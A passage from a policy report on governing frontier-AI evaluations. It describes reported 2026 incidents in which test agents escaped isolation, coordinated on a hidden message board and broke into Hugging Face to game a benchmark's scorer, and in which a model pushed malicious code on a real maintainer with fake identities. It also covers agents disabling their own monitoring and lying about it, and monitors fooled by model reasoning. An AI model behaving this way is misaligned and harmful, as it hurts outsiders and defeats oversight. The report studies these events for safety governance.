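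The institutes are the closest thing AI testing has to peers, since they do similar work and have no models to sell. However, their roles in the three exercises were unequal. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, while Canada and Kenya had no documented runs in any of them. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and set the scoring method. Canada and Kenya may have preferred these roles, and the reports may leave out some of what they did. Still, an institute that only grades answers cannot check whether the lead institute set up the model properly.

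In the pilot, the teams could explain their differences because they had run the same tests separately. In the later exercises, they mostly divided the work, which let them cover more languages and settings but gave them fewer chances to catch one another's mistakes. Neither developers nor the other institutes have a duty to respond to an institute's findings. The second report does not match scores to models, and the third does not name the models, so outsiders cannot ask the developer of the weaker model for an explanation.

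### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and they published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models that would have interfered with the tests. The testers used the models through programming interfaces, which gave them much less access than a company has to its own models.

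OpenAI tested how well Anthropic's Claude models handled conflicting instructions from developers and users, whether they resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards, and whether they made up facts or schemed against users. The Claude models handled conflicting instructions very well but resisted attempts to bypass safeguards less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic used simulated conversations and tasks to look for flattery, cooperation with misuse, attempts at self-preservation, and sabotage. It found that o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests. Every model except o3 had some problem with flattery.

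A company has little commercial reason to praise a rival's model, so Anthropic's favourable verdict on o3 is more credible than a similar one from OpenAI would have been. But the companies used different tests, so the exchange does not show whether both would have given o3 the same score on the same test. Each company also knew its own models better than its rival's and had built its tests around them.

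OpenAI and Anthropic differed mainly over what counts as a good result. In OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more and got more wrong. A company that mainly wants to avoid false statements would prefer Claude's behaviour, while one that wants a useful assistant might accept some errors. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the right balance probably lay in between. Better scoring would not settle this, because companies could agree on every measurement and still disagree about which model is safer.

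The companies were closer to being peers in expertise than the institutes are, because both build frontier models. The exchange had much less force than a nuclear inspection. It covered only released models, so the findings came too late to stop a release. Neither company had to answer the other's criticisms, and neither promised a second round. It is unclear whether one has taken place. OpenAI said that GPT-5, which it had released earlier in August, did better in several of the same areas, including flattery and misuse. GPT-5 came out only weeks after the tests, so the reported improvement is weak evidence that OpenAI changed anything in response.

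### Outside reviews of a company's evidence

An outside evaluator can also examine a company's evidence without repeating its tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some third-party evaluators instead design tests in a specialised field or provide extra staff during busy periods.

OpenAI gave an unusually full account of such a review when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Anyone could download these models and retrain them for harmful purposes, so OpenAI first did this itself to see how dangerous they could become. It showed outside experts, including METR, a draft paper and unpublished details of its training data and test software. According to OpenAI's model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations. The company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as most urgent. It replaced an outdated evaluation, for example, and explained why it had not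 adopted some of the other suggestions.

METR has tended to accept the conclusions of Anthropic's reports but question the reasoning. In October 2025, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low, but disagreed with parts of the argument. Its 2026 review of the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's Risk Report followed the same pattern.

That second review also shows why reviewers' access to information matters. METR could calculate an acceleration of 1.97 because it had the unredacted report, while readers of the public version could not have distinguished 1.97 from 1.2. METR's published findings then gave outsiders such as Ajeya Cotra information they could use.

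METR's review may have influenced Anthropic's decision in November to declare the threshold met. But the company had also made nearly four more months of progress since the date the Risk Report covered, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

METR runs evaluations but does not build frontier models, which makes it more like an auditor than a peer. It has no competing product to promote, though it depends on companies for access. A review of documents is narrower than an independent evaluation. Adan and colleagues cite a standard for third-party testing, AEF-1, under which evaluators should have open-ended use of the model, enough time and computing power, and freedom to choose their methods and present their results. Someone reviewing a report can spot a bad inference from a test but may not discover that the test itself was faulty. The institutes discovered such faults when they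 read one another's transcripts.

The reviews are also hard to compare across companies. METR's figure of 1.97 measures progress against a threshold that Anthropic defined for itself, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind define theirs differently.

Even when Anthropic's policy requires an outside review, the reviewers cannot block a release. A smaller step than giving them that power could be to require companies to publish each recommendation, along with what they changed in response or why they refused, much as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

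## The 2026 incidents during AI testing and the changes that followed

In July 2026, AI models attacked organisations and people outside the tests they were undergoing. OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Within weeks, OpenAI and AISI had changed how they run evaluations, far sooner than the EU code's two-yearly review would have required, although OpenAI's staff had first seen signs of trouble in May.

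### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can exploit software flaws. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. It did not know how many of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

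From 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks got around both restrictions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers were instances of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. By 13 July, the attackers had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

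The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows how often it had come close to discovering the problem.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
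| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which had detected and contained an attack, disclosed it publicly | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs |
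| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | It told Hugging Face, and told the public on 21 July |

The repair of 5 July was a revision after a failure, but it was too narrow because OpenAI fixed only the weaknesses it had found and left the impossible tasks in the evaluation. The agents had a new message board a day after testing resumed. As at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, nobody put the warnings together in time. Hugging Face did not learn who had attacked it until a week after the attack ended.

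OpenAI calculates that the monitoring it has since installed, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch a different one.

### Six days inside OpenAI

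OpenAI investigated with the security company CrowdStrike and invited three outside researchers. Two worked for METR, and the third, from the nonprofit Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on terms on 29 July. OpenAI set the dates the researchers could examine, and the two sides settled on seven questions, including one that OpenAI added.

The agreement barred the researchers from examining several questions that a regulator would want answered: how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned remedies would help. It also excluded the agents' attack on OpenAI's own network after 13 July. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The researchers took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

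On their first visit, the reviewers had two days and about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They questioned how OpenAI had made the selection, and the company invited them back twice. By the third visit, they had about 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The reviewers' objections led to better evidence, which is how peer review should work.

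Even so, many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too long for three people to read. The researchers delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their editing decisions, but they stand by the report's conclusions.

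Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how ExploitGym was scored, whereas OpenAI's first disclosure (2026) said they did so to obtain test solutions. Many agents already had the answers. They expected the scoring software to reject answers obtained by the wrong method, so they looked for ways to deceive it, but OpenAI's version did not check how answers were obtained. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, yet over 90% of those already active on the board soon joined it.

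The remedy depends on what the agents were trying to do. If an agent is trying to pass an impossible test, the remedy is to make the test passable or let the agent report that it can't pass. OpenAI could have responded by hiding the answers better if the agents had mainly been trying to steal them.

### What OpenAI changed and what it promised

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped training and running the main research model on 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. By then, OpenAI required monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol was given tools during evaluation or reinforcement learning. Staff are expected to pause the work after the most severe alerts unless they can establish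 within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

On 27 June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The 30-minute rule reverses that default. The incident also led OpenAI to build its test of whether models stay within their authorised targets.

Other improvements were still plans. OpenAI's technical report repeatedly uses the heading "Changes made", but the items listed under it include tools OpenAI "is developing" to halt evaluations across the company, and a protocol that "will" settle who can stop an experiment and who approves restarting it. The heading makes it look as if OpenAI had finished more than it had. The protocol is among the most important items because the early warnings failed when somebody had to decide whether to stop.

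### A British test that reached a real maintainer

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine comparison of two simulated computer networks, in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models 122 times in all. It gave them internet access and turned off their developers' cyber filters to find out what a capable attacker could do with the models.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took 19 actions outside the test, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub and used several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

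AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI told GitHub about the incident before publishing its account on 4 August, and AISI and GitHub notified the users the model had contacted. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) adds that AISI promptly brought in Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the models' developers and CAISI, the American testing body.

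A configuration error had made some of the tasks look unsolvable by permitted means, but the agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone because it had not thought this necessary. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

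AISI also had a recent warning, since the misbehaviour began four days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The day before that disclosure, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had described another model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub. Four days was enough time to suspend evaluations with open internet access, though not long to redesign one.

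### Replaying the attack

AISI then tried to find out whether Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for characters in the exercise. The model had called the maintainer a "persona" and said the people it targeted were simulated. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the model.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the incident from just before the model submitted the malicious code. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary, which it then relies on. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the responses to its actions, so nothing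 reached the outside world. In separate copies of the replay, they asked the model directly whether attacking the maintainer would be harmful and whether the rules allowed it.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. It did not usually stop until the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then it attacked in three of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true attack rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

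The result weakens the honest-mistake explanation, because the model could draw the right conclusion when asked but did not act on it. A direct prohibition was far more effective than accurate information about the target, but even with both, testers still need a barrier that stops the model from reaching outsiders.

Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have done well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. The researchers left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognised simulations too readily. The size of the gap between what models said and what they did also depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

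Anthropic found much the same when it replayed a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Stronger evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous. The finding therefore has support from two teams studying different incidents, although both used replays that a model might recognise as artificial.

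AISI and Anthropic exchanged results during their investigations, and a few researchers at each could read the unredacted transcripts. This access was closer to what INPO's inspectors get in a nuclear plant than anything in the institutes' joint exercises. However, AISI was examining a failure of its own test. It has shared the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that by October AISI had stopped giving agents open internet access by default. AISI (2026) reported extensive work on security, isolation and monitoring. It also used the incident to build a new evaluation, with 100 simulated scenarios in which a model might attack someone unrelated to its task. So AISI had acted on its main August promises within three months.

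### Failures that stayed hidden for months

Other incidents came to light only through reviews of old records. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cyber evaluations. While gathering material for METR in August, the company discovered that its search had missed some transcripts, including evidence of a fourth case from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

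The same outside company had built all four evaluations. The instructions in them told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In July, Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had repeatedly called their surroundings a simulation. In September, it withdrew that judgement and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness in the models as well. It conceded that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

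Anthropic's monitors had a similar weakness. When the company ran one set on the records of the software-library incident, the monitors missed it because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Another set, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

METR got better terms from Anthropic than it had from OpenAI. The agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. It was still voluntary, but the better terms suggest that investigations can improve from one incident to the next.

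OpenAI also began publishing cases of misbehaviour by its agents. It had released 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later it described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so and that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. This is awkward for OpenAI because its response to the July events relies heavily on monitoring.

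The delay mattered most in Australia. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The longest deadline in the American state laws gives developers 15 days to report the incidents they cover.

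### Official responses and outside demands

The European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, and since August it has been able to fine providers that fail to supply information. California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A court can order OpenAI to hand over documents that METR's researchers never saw. But lawsuits improve evaluations slowly, and they give staff a reason to be careful about what they write down.

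Other parties could only call for action. Hugging Face's chief executive wanted OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published a detailed account a month later. METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI's agreement with METR had excluded both subjects. In the United States, the sponsors of a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act said that AISI's findings made their bill more urgent, according to Callahan, in *UK AISI Finds Frontier Models Autonomously Chose Deception During Cybersecurity Evaluation*.

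| | Made | Promised or under way | Only demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, by late August | Monitoring of reasoning in high-capability tests; a 30-minute rule for severe alerts | A way to halt evaluations across the company; a protocol for who can stop and restart them | $100 million in computing power for cyber defence |
| AISI, by October | No open internet access as standard; a new test with 100 scenarios | Further work on monitoring and security | None identified |
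| Anthropic, by September | Monitors that block actions; conditions for outside testers; a new test with no permitted solution | Reasoning monitors that are harder to fool; regular reports on models' behaviour | None identified |
| Outside investigation | METR's limited inquiry at OpenAI | METR's reviews of the AISI and Anthropic incidents | Independent inquiries into root causes |

Most of the information in the first column comes only from the companies and AISI. The changes that are easiest for them to describe, such as better monitoring, are also the hardest for outsiders to check.

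### What aviation does differently

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation requires the authority investigating a serious air accident to be independent, so the airline does not decide what investigators may ask. It also makes preventing further accidents the investigation's sole purpose. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board takes technical help from the airline and the manufacturer but writes its own conclusions. Federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to withhold information.

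The board cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations, but the Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days to any addressed to it, and give reasons if it refuses. The department can therefore reject a recommendation that is mistaken or too expensive, but it cannot ignore one. The inquiry at OpenAI had no equivalent, because the company's remedies were outside the researchers' remit and nobody had a duty to reply to the researchers.

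An independent investigator for AI would also need to hear about failures promptly. A plane crash is hard to hide, but only OpenAI could see what its agents were doing in May and June. American aviation rules require operators to notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of certain serious incidents, even when nobody is hurt. A similar duty for AI developers would have to cover agents that get past their restrictions during a test, whether or not they attack anyone.

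## How the cases compare and whether the model suits frontier AI

The seven cases differ most in who reviews the work and who may change the rules.

| Case | Who sets the goal | Who has discretion | Who reviews | Who may revise | How often | What compels participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European water law | EU legislators | National governments | The Commission and other governments | Legislators; officials' working groups for the guidance | Guidance as needed; river plans every six years | EU law, weakly enforced |
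| American nuclear plants | The industry, through INPO | Each plant | Inspectors from INPO and other utilities | INPO | No fixed interval, often after incidents | Insurance, and a regulator that can shut plants |
| Company safety frameworks | Each developer | The same developer | Mostly the developer, with some outside reviewers | The developer | When it chooses; at Anthropic, from 13 months down to about one | Reputation and, increasingly, law |
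| EU code of practice | EU legislators, with details from expert drafters | Developers | The AI Office | The AI Office proposes, and each signatory decides whether to sign | Review at least every two years | Fines under the AI Act; extra scrutiny for non-signatories |
| American state laws and federal testing | State legislatures; the President | Developers; the NSA's director in federal testing | State agencies, and auditors in Illinois; federal agencies | Legislatures and New York's regulator; federal agencies | Yearly advice in California; no published federal interval | State fines; fear of export controls |
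| Evaluators checking each other | The institutes or companies involved | Whoever runs the tests | Other institutes, rival developers or METR | The institutes, for their guidance | Irregularly | Very little |
| Changes after the 2026 incidents | OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic, each for its own tests | The same organisations | The same organisations, and METR on agreed terms | The same organisations | Within weeks or months of an incident | Publicity and the threat of legal action |

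Organisations change rules fastest when they write them for themselves, because nobody else has to agree. The EU and the American states need legislators or signatories to agree to most changes, which takes longer but gives outsiders a say. The federal agencies build no frontier models, but they can still replace their secret benchmark quickly.

The AI cases are weakest at comparison. All of them leave developers or testers wide discretion, and most produce reports. But among them, only the government institutes have run the same test on the same model and traced the differences in their results, and they have no power over developers. The AI Office has that power and receives the reports, but it has not publicly indicated that it compares the companies' methods. Only the nuclear plants have combined expert peers, regular comparison and a regulator ready to act on a bad result.

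### How old the evidence behind a rule becomes

Suppose a regulator finishes gathering evidence today and needs L months to turn it into a rule in force. The evidence is L months old on the rule's first day. If the rule then stays in force for a revision interval of T months, the evidence is L + t months old at any point t months into that interval. Since t rises steadily from 0 to T, its average is T/2. So

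average age = L + T/2, and greatest age = L + T.

The EU's code provides rough values for a slow cycle. Drafting began about ten months before the Act's duties took effect in August 2025, and the AI Office need only review the code every two years. If L is 10 months and T is 24 months, the evidence is 22 months old on average and 34 months old just before the next version. These figures somewhat overstate the evidence's age because the drafters gathered some of it while drafting, but they also assume that every review produces a new text on time. If a company acts on evidence within a month and revises its framework yearly, L is 1 month and T is 12 months, so the evidence is 7 months old on average and 13 months old just before the next revision.

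These ages matter because tests eventually stop being useful. If a test is new when the regulator gathers its evidence and lasts S months, it remains useful for a share (S − L)/T of the time the rule is in force, bounded between zero and one. FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted about 14 months, and ARC-AGI-3 about six on the setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

| Cycle | L | T | Average age | Greatest age | Useful share, 14-month test | Useful share, 6-month test |
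|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 | 24 | 22 | 34 | 17% | 0% |
| Slow drafting, with revisions back to back | 10 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 40% | 0% |
| Fast | 1 | 12 | 7 | 13 | 100% | 42% |

The EU's code names no benchmark, so these figures apply only to a rule that does. The slow cycle cannot work for such a rule, because the six-month test would have expired before the rule took effect.

Cutting a month from the drafting time (L) makes the evidence a month newer on average, while cutting a month from the time between revisions (T) makes it only half a month newer. Regulators should therefore try to draft faster before they promise more frequent reviews. If a regulator starts each revision only when the last one takes effect, T cannot be shorter than L, so with ten months of drafting the evidence will be at least 15 months old on average.

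Regulators can also let events start a revision. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Evidence-First Regulation* (2026) treats American air quality standards as one of the best existing examples of planned learning, but notes that they are reviewed on a fixed schedule, not when conditions change. Most American rules get less follow-up. Agencies put far more work into predicting a rule's effects than into checking them later, although the predictions are often wrong. The paper cites a study of 13 environmental regulations in which, in nearly 70% of cases, companies complied in ways the agency had not expected.

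If saturation of the 14-month test in the earlier example triggered the next revision, the new rule would take effect after ten months of drafting, in month 24 instead of month 34. The useless test would then stay in force for ten months instead of 20. The trigger removes the wait for the scheduled review but not the drafting time. A rule could close most of the remaining gap by stating in advance what happens when its test saturates. For example, developers might have to run the more expensive laboratory study until the regulator approves a new test.

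A trigger for revision doesn't work if the people who see the event fail to recognise it, as happened at OpenAI in May and June 2026. The trigger should therefore be something outsiders can see, such as a published score, or something developers must report, such as an agent getting past its restrictions. The EU's code requires a new Model Report after many such events. The AI Office may propose an update to the code at the same time, but is not required to.

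### Whether AI developers fit the model

Experimentalist governance assumes that nobody yet knows how to reach the goal. This is true of evaluations, but the uncertainty goes further than in the two older cases. European officials could not define good ecological status in 2000, but they could recognise a dead river. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that drug regulators usually know where to look for harm, such as the liver, and can estimate how likely it is. Testers of frontier models may not have imagined the harm they need to look for. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* describes how authorities in the early days of steam trains worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour, but overlooked the risk of boilers exploding.

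Peer review helps with this only if the peers consider different risks. If every developer tests for the same four risks, comparing results will improve those tests but reveal little about a fifth. The EU's requirement for open-ended testing partly addresses this problem. Government institutes may also be better placed to look for neglected risks because they have no product to defend.

The governance model also needs enough units to compare. European water policy began with 15 governments, and INPO compared 66 nuclear sites. Only 12 AI companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025, and fewer compete at the frontier. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, counts the small number of firms as an advantage because the state can monitor them without first growing much larger. That is right for supervision, but having so few firms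 makes learning harder. Each developer mostly tests its own models, so a better result could come from a better method or from a different model. In such a small group, companies could also often guess whose poor result it was, even if the AI Office removed the names.

These developers compete for the same customers. Ball warns that sharing safety information directly could break competition law, and recommends that a government or private body pass it between them. This would solve the legal problem, but companies would still have a commercial reason to share as little as possible.

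It is uncertain whether one developer's accident would hurt the others as badly as Three Mile Island hurt the nuclear utilities. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Two weeks after the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models, OpenAI limited its own new release at the government's request. But California sued only OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and a customer who loses confidence in one company's model can move to another's. Until developers expect to suffer from one another's failures, they have less reason than the utilities had to demand better practice from a careless competitor.

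### When the first failure may be the last

Zeitlin and Rangoni make experimentation conditional on one unit's experiment not endangering the rest. A badly managed river mostly harms the people and wildlife near it, and neighbouring authorities can learn from the mistake. A frontier model that helped somebody start a pandemic would harm people everywhere. Carpenter and Ezell raise this as a problem for any incremental approach, because the most severe harms may be hard to recover from.

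Much of the learning in the seven cases came after failures such as Three Mile Island and the 2026 incidents. To illustrate the risk of learning this way, suppose that each year's rules leave a 1% chance (an invented figure) of an irreversible catastrophe. The chance of at least one in ten years is then just under 10%. If learning halves the risk every year, the ten-year figure falls to about 2%, and half of that comes in the first year, before anyone has learned anything. If models become more dangerous as quickly as the rules improve, the figure stays near 10% despite the learning.

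Many AI failures are recoverable, as those of July 2026 appear to have been. Such incidents provide lessons and do tolerable harm, which is a good reason to require prompt reports of near misses. Other events are hard to reverse even when no catastrophe follows. For example, nobody can recall a model's weights once they have leaked or the developer has published them. Carpenter and Ezell also note that a drug that fails its trials poses no threat while it goes unused, but thieves can steal an unreleased model and use it.

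A supporter of experimentalism can reply that rule-makers can fix a minimum set of safeguards and revise only the tests. The rules could always require developers to protect their most capable models from theft, keep agents under test away from outsiders' computers, and stop a run when they cannot explain a severe alert. Rule-makers can set these requirements without knowing the best way to measure a model's biology skills. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) give this reply some support in *From Principles to Rules*. They want regulators to start mostly with broad principles, but accept that some requirements could already be specific rules.

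The reply is convincing as long as test results do not determine when the safeguards apply. Most safety frameworks use capability thresholds to trigger safeguards, so if a test misses the capability, even a permanent safeguard never comes into force. To prevent this, the minimum safeguards would have to apply to every new frontier model until the developer showed that the model did not need them. That would delay some harmless models and place the burden of uncertainty on the developer.

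Safeguards can also go out of date. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents, but they got out. A rule requiring that no agent can reach outsiders will last longer than one specifying which software to use, but inspectors will find it harder to check. Even so, experimentalism suits the search for better tests much more than the decision about how much irreversible risk to accept, because a mistake in a test can usually be corrected if the safeguards hold.

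### Experiments that taught regulators little

A regime can run experiments for years without anyone showing that its regulators learned from them. The best-documented example is the financial sandbox, which usually applies fewer rules to companies and lowers their risk of punishment during a trial period. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced the first one in 2015, and more than 50 countries have copied it.

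Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, reviewed the first ten years of sandboxes. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements had studied British participants' access to capital, survival and patents, and concluded that sandboxes help young companies raise money and innovate. It is unclear why sandboxes helped with fundraising. Investors may have learned more about the companies, or may simply have treated admission as a seal of approval. Allen found no comparable evidence on whether sandboxes had improved regulation.

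The companies in a sandbox are an unrepresentative sample. Those that already comply with the law have no need to apply, and those that believe the law does not cover them stay away. Regulators then choose among the applicants, often without clear criteria. Sandboxes also take a lot of resources to run. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for a 2019 report said they had significantly underestimated how much they would need, and the report concluded that regulators could answer most of their questions without a live trial.

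Canadian regulators used sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms. According to research that Allen cites, they tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from conventional securities, or after customers had suffered enough harm to draw public attention. They also kept using the sandbox arrangements to oversee platforms long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. Cooperation between countries fared worse. A network of financial regulators invited companies to test products in several countries. Of the 38 that applied, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. The network has not run a second round.

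Allen has criticised sandboxes for years, and a shortage of studies does not prove that regulators learned nothing. Sandboxes also relax the rules for participants, while the EU's code of practice does not. The sampling problem applies more directly to frontier AI. The code's signatories and the developers in the American federal scheme volunteered, so the authorities will learn least about the companies that stayed out. The AI Act also requires every EU member state to set up or join a sandbox for AI, and those sandboxes could repeat the same mistakes.

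As a precaution, a regulator could write down what it wants to find out before an experiment starts, and record afterwards whether the answer changed a rule. The GW Regulatory Studies Center proposes a version of this for American regulation. When it adopts a rule, an agency would publish what it intends to measure, so that researchers, companies and the public could add their own evidence before the rule is reviewed. The agency could still leave a failed rule in place, because the review would not bind it.

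### Four rival designs

Other proposals respond to the same uncertainty by moving the decisions elsewhere.

| Design | Who sets the goal | Who has discretion | Who reviews | Who may revise, and how often | What compels participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Legislators and a regulator | The regulator | The regulator, using the developer's tests | The regulator or legislators, at no fixed interval | A developer cannot release a model without approval |
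| Principles that harden into rules | Policymakers | Developers at first, less so later | Regulators and third parties | Regulators, as knowledge grows | Law |
| Licensed private regulators | Government | The private regulators | Private regulators check developers; government checks private regulators | Private regulators, whenever they find a better method | A legal duty, or protection from lawsuits |
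| State capacity first | Government, mostly later | Developers | Government agencies, using developers' reports | Government, when the evidence calls for it | Reporting duties |

Approval before release is the most direct safeguard against irreversible harm, because the regulator decides before the public is exposed. Carpenter and Ezell define it as required testing combined with a veto based on the results. The two powers reinforce each other. A company tests more because a refusal would keep its product off the market, and it has a reason to behave well because it will need approval for its next product too.

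The regulator's veto is only as good as the test it relies on. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk is perhaps the greatest obstacle to approving AI models the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs. It is also hard to say what the regulator has approved, because anybody with the weights can retrain a model or give it new tools, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, because developers alter their models almost weekly.

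An approval rule that applied only at release would not have covered the July 2026 break-in, which happened during an evaluation. Carpenter and Ezell discuss requiring approval earlier, for large training runs or for the data centres where developers train and store models. Earlier approval would cover such cases, but a regulator would then have to judge a model before anyone could test it.

The history of drug regulation shows that a system of approval can grow out of lighter regulation. A 1906 law let the American government act against drugs only after they were on sale. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved and crises created political pressure. European regulators were long more lenient than the FDA but moved towards its stricter approach, although one might have expected a race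 to the bottom. Requiring approval has not guaranteed that drugs are studied further once they are on sale. Five years after the FDA's 2008 approvals, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies of those drugs.

Schuett and colleagues propose a similar but much quicker path from principles to rules. Developers would first have to follow broad principles under close supervision, while regulators urgently built expertise. The requirements would become more specific as knowledge improved. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have the wrong incentives, and that regulators can judge whether a practice is adequate more easily than they can prescribe one. They accept that more detailed rules might be better from the start if those assumptions are wrong.

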